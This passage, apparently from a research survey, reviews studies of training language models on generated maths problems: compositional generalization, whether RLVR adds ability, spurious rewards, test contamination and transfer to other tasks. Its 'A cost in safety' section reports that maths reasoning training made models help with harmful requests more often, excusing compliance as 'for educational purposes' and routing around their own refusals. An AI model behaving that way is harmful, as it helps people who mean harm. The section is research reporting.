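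Some patterns stayed difficult even with practice. One way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The three-number side of the division comes last, so a model writing from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 before it has written the divisor. Among the smallest model's answers whose final operation was division, 88% were right when each side had two numbers, 77% when the three-number side came first and 61% when it came last. For the largest model, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%.

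Park and colleagues describe this as a problem of looking ahead. They also trained models by supervised fine-tuning, and these learned the patterns in a different order, so the puzzles' difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

The study also shows how a generator can leave gaps in a large dataset. Scripts for Countdown usually choose numbers and operations at random and keep the puzzles whose target is between 1 and 99. The pattern A + B + C + D can arise in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one, and multiplication and division often give results outside the range. Most of the puzzles are therefore simple sums. Park and colleagues chose the pattern first and then found numbers to fit it, so every pattern had a similar share.

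### Training on joined problems

If models find combinations difficult, an obvious remedy is to train on combinations. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, had a language model join existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Applied to two school problems from earlier sections, the method would give something like this:

Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Let X be the total. Y is 67 less than X. James buys Y packs of beef, each weighing four pounds, at $5.50 a pound. How much does he pay?

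Natalia sold 72 clips, so James buys 5 packs and pays $110. The original problem about James has the same answer, so the developers already know it.

The researchers wanted harder problems because easy ones become useless in reinforcement learning. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, training has no basis for favouring one attempt over another. This happened with about three quarters of the 12,000 MATH problems they used to train Qwen3-4B-Base. They joined the same problems in pairs to make about 199,000 new ones.

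They then tested the models on chains of three problems. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 40% after training on single problems and 69% after training on pairs. The 8-billion and 30-billion models gained 27 and 20 points, and the 14-billion model, which started at 70%, gained 10.

These gains are large, but they don't necessarily mean that the models became better at combining problems. If a model solves each part independently with probability p, it solves a chain of three with probability p³. An improvement from 74% to 88.5% on single parts would alone raise the score on triples from about 40% to 69%. A chain of three also just repeats the link that the models had trained on in pairs, so in Park and colleagues' terms it tests length more than structure.

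A comparison using 12,000 problems of each kind gives better evidence that the link between problems matters. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.1% on six benchmarks after training on the original problems and 30.3% after training on joined pairs. It averaged only 24.8% after training on prompts that put two problems one after the other without joining them, and 28.0% after training on joined pairs with the first answer supplied. The model therefore benefited from having to find the first answer and use it.

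Joined problems also make it harder to reach the right answer through a wrong argument. Only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed had the correct final answer but the wrong value for the first problem.

### Is it enough to practise each skill separately?

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training on single skills with training on combinations of them. The tasks involve simple operations on lists and other data structures. For example, inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task adds more operations, such as deleting the item at position 0 to get [2, 4, 3] and then inserting 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3].

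Training on single operations usually made Qwen3-4B-Instruct better at single operations but hardly helped it with sequences of them. Training on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. On these tasks, the model could do each operation almost perfectly, but after training on single operations it solved almost none of the longer ones.

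A model can have good average accuracy on single steps and still make an error that ruins a sequence. In an example adapted from the researchers' proof, a model inserts the numbers from 1 to 20 into an empty list, one at a time. If it always gets the first 19 insertions right and the last one wrong, it will score 95% on a test of the separate insertions and 0% on the complete task. More generally, a sequence creates situations that may be rare in single-step training, such as deleting an item from a list that several earlier operations have changed.

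A weakness of this comparison is that both groups trained for the same number of rounds, even though a sequence of ten operations contains ten times as much practice as a single one. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* by giving each model about 5,000 steps in total. Their tasks apply operations such as reversing or duplicating to a string of Greek letters. With ordinary letters, reversing ABC gives CBA, and then duplicating each letter gives CCBBAA. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions, except in the last row of the table, where they used only the final answers.

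| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Three-step chains | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three- and five-step chains | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Three-step chains, answers only | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

Training on short chains prepared the model for long ones much better than the same amount of training on single steps. But the model made more errors per step as the chains grew. If it had stayed as accurate per step as it was on three-step chains, it would have solved 98% of the nine-step ones (0.993³), not 79%. One possible reason is that the duplicating operation doubles the length of the string, so later steps can involve much more text.

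The models didn't need to practise every operation in a chain. When one operation appeared only in single-step examples, the models still solved 67% to 87% of the nine-step tasks. It seems a model can learn from other operations how to carry a result forward, then do the same with one it has only seen alone.

In the standard format, the model wrote down the current string and the remaining operations at each step. Without this record, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%.

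These results suggest another reason why OMEGA's combined problems were so difficult. The list and string tasks specify which operations to carry out and in what order, and the joined problems in *Composition-RL* also present their parts in order. A model that knows each part then only has to follow the steps without losing track. OMEGA's polynomial problem doesn't mention factorising, so the model also has to work out which steps to take.

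School word problems fall in between, because the solver must work out which quantities depend on which. The small model in *Physics of Language Models* still solved longer problems than it had trained on, though Puduppully and colleagues found that models don't always reach such answers through valid steps.

The training method may matter too. He, Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning held up better than supervised fine-tuning on tasks longer than those in training. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found that adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning mostly raised scores by less than five points on language tasks, such as turning "jump twice and turn left" into a list of actions. On commands longer than those in training, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 12% to 18% or 23%, depending on the reward.

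### How different are the test problems?

Liang and colleagues also tried a more realistic kind of distribution shift. They fine-tuned two models on 30,000 examples from MetaMath's dataset and tested them on GSM8K. They chose the examples either at random or to differ from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of the answer.

| Training examples | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.1% | 79.2% |
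| Different topics | 37.5% | 78.6% |
| Different number of steps | 36.6% | 79.5% |
| Different answer sizes | 38.7% | 79.1% |

The differences are small, and several are within the variation between training runs. They may not show that models cope well with unfamiliar problems, because MetaMath's examples are rewritten versions of training problems from GSM8K and MATH, and even the selected ones may closely resemble the test problems. Liang and colleagues describe the setup as a shift within one family of problems. The filter for the number of steps also accepts both unusually short and unusually long problems, so it doesn't specifically test whether a model can go from easy problems to hard ones.

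He, Li and colleagues found much less transfer when the new task required something the model had not been trained to do. They trained a model to build binary search trees, which sort numbers by putting smaller ones to the left and larger ones to the right. They then tested it on building a similar tree for points with two coordinates, which also requires dividing the points along one coordinate or the other. Training on the simpler trees helped only a little, while training directly on the new task helped much more. The model also gained little on versions of the original task written as stories, such as one about patients booking appointments. These versions need no new tree operation, but the model has to recognise the original task in the story.

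How closely two tasks are related can matter more than how difficult they are. In another experiment, Sun, Cao and colleagues used puzzles based on the computer game Manufactoria, in which the model writes a program to sort robots by the sequence of colours on their tapes. In the target task, the program had to recognise tapes containing a particular sequence. The original model had failed all 128 attempts at each of these puzzles. After some basic practice, one copy of the model trained on recognising other colour patterns, and another trained on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary digits and compared the resulting numbers. When both copies then trained on the target task, the first learned to solve nearly all the puzzles, while the second still failed most of them.

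## Does reinforcement learning on checkable problems add ability or bring out what was there?

The Manufactoria model's success on puzzles it had never solved before looks like a new ability. But many researchers think that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. If they are right, generating more problems for this training will make a model more reliable without extending what it can do.

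### One step of training

Most of the studies in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or something close to it. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each solution then gets an advantage, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define as follows:

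advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model tries Natalia's problem four times and answers 72, 96, 24 and 60. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct solution has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one has about −0.6. Training makes every token in the correct solution more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If the four answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

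A rule called clipping limits how much an update can change a token's probability, for example to within 20% of its old value. A token at 50% can then rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

### What could the base model already do?

To find out what a model could do before reinforcement learning, researchers give it many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail in a single attempt, but it has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts.

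Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. For example, on a test with two problems, a base model might solve the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Its pass@1 would rise from 6% to 45%, but its pass@256 would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

Whether a model can solve a problem is a meaningful question only if the number of attempts is limited. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem.

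Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The models tested on mathematics included Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

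On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely and adds no new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved many more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had, presumably because the teacher supplied reasoning that the base model lacked.

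*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover for Qwen3-14B, whose pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test. Yue and colleagues' evidence is much stronger because they found the pattern in many models and in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is very hard.

### Rewards with no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found a stranger reason to doubt that RLVR teaches mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DeepScaleR problems but changed what earned a reward. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

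| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models, however, usually improved little or got worse with random rewards.

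Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often wrote Python code in its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with the spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to about 90% or more. The increase in code can explain only part of the improvement. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, writing code every time would have raised the score by 11.5 points.

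In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, the random increases and decreases should cancel out on average. A 20% limit can stop an unlikely token from rising further, but it never stops a token with a probability of 85%, which would have to reach 102% to hit the limit. Training can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Chen and colleagues calculate that this bias is too small to guide learning. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they attribute to the models' strength, since random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when a model is usually right.

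Some of the gains may not be improvements in mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several studies of this kind underestimated the starting score. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its base version when the base version gets a few worked examples in the prompt. Otherwise, the training may only have taught the model the expected format.

### Did Qwen remember the test?

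In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that test problems were in the Qwen models' training data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. In one case, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question, about when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems.

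If random rewards were only helping Qwen recall MATH-500, they shouldn't help with new problems. Wu and colleagues therefore generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on 700 of each kind. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved performance. With random rewards, training was unstable and any gains were small, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

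The evidence of contamination is convincing, but the experiment doesn't prove that contamination caused the gains from random rewards. The new problems tested arithmetic instead of competition mathematics, and the correct rewards gave partial credit for close answers.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did find gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, so memory can't be the whole explanation. They tested saved copies of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. Random rewards began to produce large gains only in mid-training, a stage after pretraining in which a model learns from a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts.

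The largest reported gains come from the luckiest runs. In one experiment with random rewards, the best of 16 runs improved from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points.

In another experiment, the model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens that followed an instruction to solve a math problem. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned mathematics from random tokens and random rewards, so this is strong evidence that training can bring out an ability that is already there. It doesn't rule out that correct rewards also add new ability.

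### Lucky guesses and longer training

One reply to the sceptics is that pass@k also counts lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a solution only if a second model judged its reasoning correct and complete. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

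Yue and colleagues had already checked by hand whether the base model was guessing. For 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model rarely solved, at least one of its solutions was sound. The same was true for five of the six clear cases on AIME 2024. The automatic judge covered far more solutions, but it may have underrated the base model's, which could leave out steps and still rest on the right idea.

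Wen and colleagues also explain how GRPO can favour sound reasoning even when the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose half of a model's attempts are sound, and sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%. The average reward is 0.55, so sound attempts have an average advantage of about 0.7 and unsound ones about −0.7. But GRPO can't reinforce sound reasoning if none of the attempts are sound.

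Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. ProRL, a method from NVIDIA, continues reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), such long training extended the range of solvable problems most where the starting model was weak.

ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had reached this point and gave it 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16. Its mathematics scores began to rise again. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, 16 attempts have an 8% chance of including a correct solution, and 512 have a 92% chance.

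Liu and colleagues also show how training can lose correct solutions. When an update makes the sampled correct solutions more likely, it may make others less likely, including correct ones the model didn't sample. This problem shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Yue and colleagues had tried 32 attempts instead of 8 and found only a slight improvement, but 32 is still far fewer than 512.

### Problems the base model never solved

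More recent studies examine problems that the starting model always fails. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model also became unable to solve a growing number of other problems that it could solve before.

Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem is out of reach. A base model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and it would still have a 23% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts without further training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* provides stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability. A model trained with a modified method solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained version solved, and both of those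 models gave the new solutions low probabilities. Three problems are very few, but the low probabilities are the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found when they made the same kind of check.

*AuXSpec* reports a larger difference on a task where the model writes formal conditions that a program must satisfy. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 33 problems that its earlier version had failed 256 times, and failed only one that the earlier version had solved.

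The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1, but pass@32 fell.

### A model with a known training history

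Outsiders don't know what the base models in these studies learned in pretraining, except in the studies on OLMo. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training their own models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on generated problems.

Their generator first creates a network of quantities that depend on each other, then turns it into a story. For example, Cedar Valley has two elephants, South Zoo has four more lions than Cedar Valley has elephants, and the question asks for the total number of animals. The solution takes two operations, 2 + 4 = 6 and 2 + 6 = 8. The same network could produce a story about schools or a film festival, so the researchers could control the number of operations and the setting separately. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final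 answer were right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

In the main experiment, the model was pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Separate copies were then trained with reinforcement learning, each on about 200,000 problems at one of four difficulty levels.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 percentage points. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations brought little progress because nearly every attempt failed, leaving almost nothing to reward.

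Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides. Sceptics mostly test ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, while the studies that find new abilities often use unusual tasks. Their explanation is plausible, and the Manufactoria result fits it, though the limits may differ for much larger models.

### How much must a model see first?

In another experiment, the pretraining data had zoo problems with up to 20 operations but school problems with only two. The researchers varied the share of school problems, then applied reinforcement learning to an equal mix of both settings with up to 20 operations. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to longer school problems. With 1%, it succeeded even on the longest, and pass@128 improved by up to 60 percentage points.

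One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, so the model had seen many simple school problems. The researchers tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, and the absolute number of examples may matter more than the percentage. The type of example matters too. When the school problems in pretraining covered the full range from 2 to 20 operations, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

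The new setting also had to appear often enough in reinforcement learning. With 1% simple school problems in pretraining, the model improved little on longer ones when they made up 0% or 1% of the reinforcement learning data. At 10%, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points, and adding more brought diminishing gains.

### Worked solutions before rewards

The same study tested mid-training, in which the model learns from worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations before reinforcement learning. To compare the methods fairly, Zhang and colleagues gave them equal amounts of computing. Reinforcement learning on one problem, with six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens each, uses about as much computing as ordinary training on 20,480 tokens (5/3 × 6 × 2,048), so the same amount of computing covers far more worked solutions than reinforcement learning problems.

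Combining the two methods beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, which had 15 to 20 operations. Spending 20% of the budget on reinforcement learning gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% worked better on the hardest problems.

The advantage didn't hold for every budget and measure. At budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, though the 80% split still had the highest pass@1. Mid-training seems to give the model a better start, which matters less when the model has enough compute to explore for longer.

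The generator can also check individual steps. Basing 80% of the reward on these steps and 20% on the answer raised pass@1 on the hardest problems from 5.6% to 9.9%.

### Which generated problems help?

These results suggest different uses for generated data at each stage of training. In pretraining, simple problems in many settings can give a model the basic skills that later training combines. Including more difficult problems in pretraining also generally improved both the base model and the final one in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, though reinforcement learning added less once pretraining covered those problems well. In mid-training, worked solutions slightly beyond the model's current level are an efficient way to prepare it for harder problems.

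Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing reinforcement learning problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time produces both right and wrong answers in 81% of groups of 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1% or 99.9%, fewer than 2% of groups are mixed. A million more problems at either extreme would therefore add very little, which is why Composition-RL joined easy problems into harder ones. The right difficulty also changes as the model improves, so a generator with adjustable difficulty is more useful than a large fixed collection.

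Training on problems that the model rarely solves also carries risks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training is most likely to lose a correct solution on these problems, and proposes protecting the base model's behaviour on them. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that learning hard problems can make a model forget easy ones. Developers can reduce the risk of losing correct solutions with more attempts per problem, and should keep testing the model on easier problems.

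If a model never solves a type of problem, it is usually better to generate easier versions or worked solutions. Templates can supply both without a stronger model, because the program that generates the problem can also generate the solution steps. For competition problems without such a program, developers usually need a stronger model or a person to write the solutions.

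## Does training on maths problems improve reasoning outside mathematics?

So far, nearly all the tests have been in mathematics or related tasks such as number puzzles and programming. Some researchers hoped the benefits would spread further. *Math for AI* (2024) describes the idea that learning to solve maths problems could make language models better at complex reasoning in general, as some neuroscience studies suggest it does for people. If so, synthetic maths data would be useful for much more than maths exams, because long chains of reasoning are scarce in most subjects but easy to generate in mathematics.

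### Maths-trained models on other tests

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models. They used four maths benchmarks, four tests of other reasoning (coding, science, planning and medicine), and four tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions or answering questions about a passage.

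They summarised the results in a Transferability Index. For each test, they divided the model's gain by its score before reasoning training, so a rise from 10% to 15% counts as 50%. The index compares the averages of these relative gains:

transferability = (average relative gain on the other tests / average relative gain in maths) × 100

A negative index means a model improved in mathematics but got worse elsewhere. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) models had a negative index, while five of the six reinforcement learning models had a positive one. On reasoning tests outside mathematics, only one of the SFT models got worse.

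This comparison isn't quite fair to SFT. Seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already trained to follow instructions. The reinforcement learning models all started from base models, which had less of this ability to lose.

### The same problems with two kinds of training

Huan and colleagues trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 maths problems. They trained one copy to reproduce a larger model's correct solutions, including its long reasoning, and another with reinforcement learning (GRPO). The larger model was Qwen3-32B. Both runs went through the problems about one and a half times.

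| Test | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

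The two copies improved by similar amounts in mathematics and science. Outside those subjects, the SFT copy mostly got worse, while the reinforcement learning copy improved, though only slightly on some tests. The reinforcement learning copy used far more computing because it wrote 16 attempts at every problem.

The fall on HaluEval probably reflects the form of the model's answers rather than a disastrous loss of factual accuracy. Models must answer yes or no to whether a text contains invented information, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% must usually be failing to answer in a form that the marking program recognises, which would still annoy a user.

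The separate scores are more informative than the index here. A third copy, trained on solutions without the thinking, improved so little in mathematics that the index formula divided by a very small number. This gave it an index of 741.5 on the other reasoning tests, compared with 79.6 for the reinforcement learning copy. The planning test also dominates the average, because all the copies gained over 50 points on it from the base model's score of 10.7%.

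### Learning from one's own attempts

Training is on-policy when a model learns from text it has just written, as in reinforcement learning, and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere, such as a stronger model's solutions. In the 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Huan and colleagues conclude that on-policy training is what makes skills transfer, whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervised learning.

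Their explanation is that off-policy training changes more of the model than it needs to. To measure this in the 2025 version, they gave the models the same questions before and after training and recorded the internal state at each layer. They reduced these states to two dimensions and calculated how far their average moved. On maths questions, the average moved 8.5 units with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with SFT on long thinking.

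They also compared the models' word choices, partly by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. On IFEval, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after SFT without thinking. One task was to write a resignation email with the title in double angle brackets. In the reinforcement learning model's response, only 14 tokens differed in rank from the base model's preferences, including "formally" and the brackets. In the SFT model's response, 158 tokens did, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which had carried over from long maths solutions.

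The evidence on word choice is easier to connect to the failures than the evidence on internal states. On the tasks that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning moved the internal states about as far (36.9) as SFT on long thinking did (38.2), yet the model trained with reinforcement learning improved while the other got much worse. SFT without thinking moved them about three times as far (113.7) but did less damage on average than SFT on long thinking. This measure of drift therefore can't explain the losses by itself.

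*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that training a model on another model's text does damage mainly because the style of reasoning is unfamiliar. Its authors trained a model on lists of three-digit numbers written by another model, Llama-8B, which contain no reasoning to imitate. This did less damage than training on other text from a different model. On this account, the damage is shallow, and a little further training can reverse most of it.

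Developers can also combine the two approaches. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates its own solutions and a stronger model gives feedback on every token. Qwen3 and GLM-5 were both trained using this method.

### What happens with longer training?

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some earlier experiments stopped too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, they found large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere, much as Huan and colleagues had.

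They then continued for eight passes. Scores on coding, science and following instructions often fell at first, but recovered and ended above the base model's. Early in training, the model's responses became very long, and it kept exploring unproductive paths. Later, its responses became shorter and more accurate, and the correct ones contained more checking. The researchers think a model copies the appearance of careful reasoning before it learns to reason carefully.

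Ren and colleagues found that repeating examples was more useful than adding new ones when the amount of training was fixed. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern, with two passes through half the examples usually beating one pass through all of them. But the larger dataset was still useful with more training. Ren and colleagues got their best result, 63.3%, from eight passes through all 20,000 examples, which took eight times as much training.

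Longer training didn't help every model. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models improved less than the 14-billion model, and the 1.7-billion model gained little or got worse on every test. This smallest model also kept writing long responses, so it may have learned only to copy the style. Even the 14-billion model's maths scores eventually fell when it was trained for 16 passes over the data at a high, constant learning rate.

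### What a number game can teach

Ren and colleagues also compared four training sets of about 20,000 examples each. Three used the same maths questions with different solutions. The fourth had no ordinary maths problems, only the number game Countdown with long solutions by Qwen3-32B. These are the scores for Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
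|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long thinking | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Maths without the thinking | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Maths with human-written solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long thinking | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on Countdown, a simple game, raised the AIME score by 27 points, while training on real maths problems without the thinking raised it by about two. Countdown also helped more with coding and science. Its solutions involve a lot of trying something, noticing that it fails and going back, and the researchers think the model learned to use this procedure elsewhere.

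But Countdown contains no geometry or algebra, so the model must already have learned most of the mathematics it used on AIME. Training on the game probably taught it to spend longer on a problem and use what it had already learned. The results for a weaker base model, InternLM2.5-20B, fit this explanation. After training on Countdown, it improved by less than a point on both maths tests, and its score for following instructions fell from 51.1% to 39.6%.

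Training on the human-written solutions harmed performance the most, even though they answered the same questions. Many of these solutions were short or skipped steps. Someone who tested only this dataset might have concluded that SFT on mathematics doesn't transfer at all.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Huan and colleagues compared training methods, using the same base model, problems and number of passes. Ren and colleagues used one method and varied the length of training, the solutions and the base model. The two studies agree on what happens after a short period of SFT, so their results are compatible.

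The disagreement is about the cause. The solutions Ren and colleagues used for training also came from another model, so off-policy training doesn't always prevent transfer. The SFT copy in Huan and colleagues' experiment had about 140 updates, compared with 640 in the longer experiment, and might have recovered with more training. On-policy training may still be the safer choice for a developer, since it avoided most of the losses without eight passes through the data.

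Ren and colleagues ran their own comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning, using the same base model, questions and number of updates. This time, SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and the results on general tasks were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and reinforcement learning is sensitive to the design of the reward.

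### A cost in safety

The training that improved reasoning also made the models more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested three base models on 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. All three complied substantially more often after training on maths with long thinking. Training on the same questions and final solutions without the thinking had a much smaller effect.

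The base models often refused in one sentence. After training, a model might begin with a warning, justify giving the information as "for educational purposes", and then provide it. An automated search found such excuses in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training without the thinking, and 67.3% after training with it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse.

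The real difference may be smaller than the percentages, because the program searched each response for several suspicious phrases, and a longer response has more room for them. These were also base models, and developers normally add safety training later. But the maths data contained nothing harmful, so filtering it for dangerous content wouldn't have prevented this.

### From word problems to reading

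In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on generated problems helps models answer questions that require several facts from different texts. One of their sources was GSM-∞, a program that turns random networks of quantities into school word problems. They trained small models on 10,000 of these problems and tested the models on HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining two Wikipedia paragraphs.

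They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model includes. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and a model writes "Curie", the shares are 1 and 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67.

| Model and test | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, word problems | 2% | 77% | 65% |
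| Qwen3-0.6B, HotpotQA | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, word problems | 14% | 77% | 85% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

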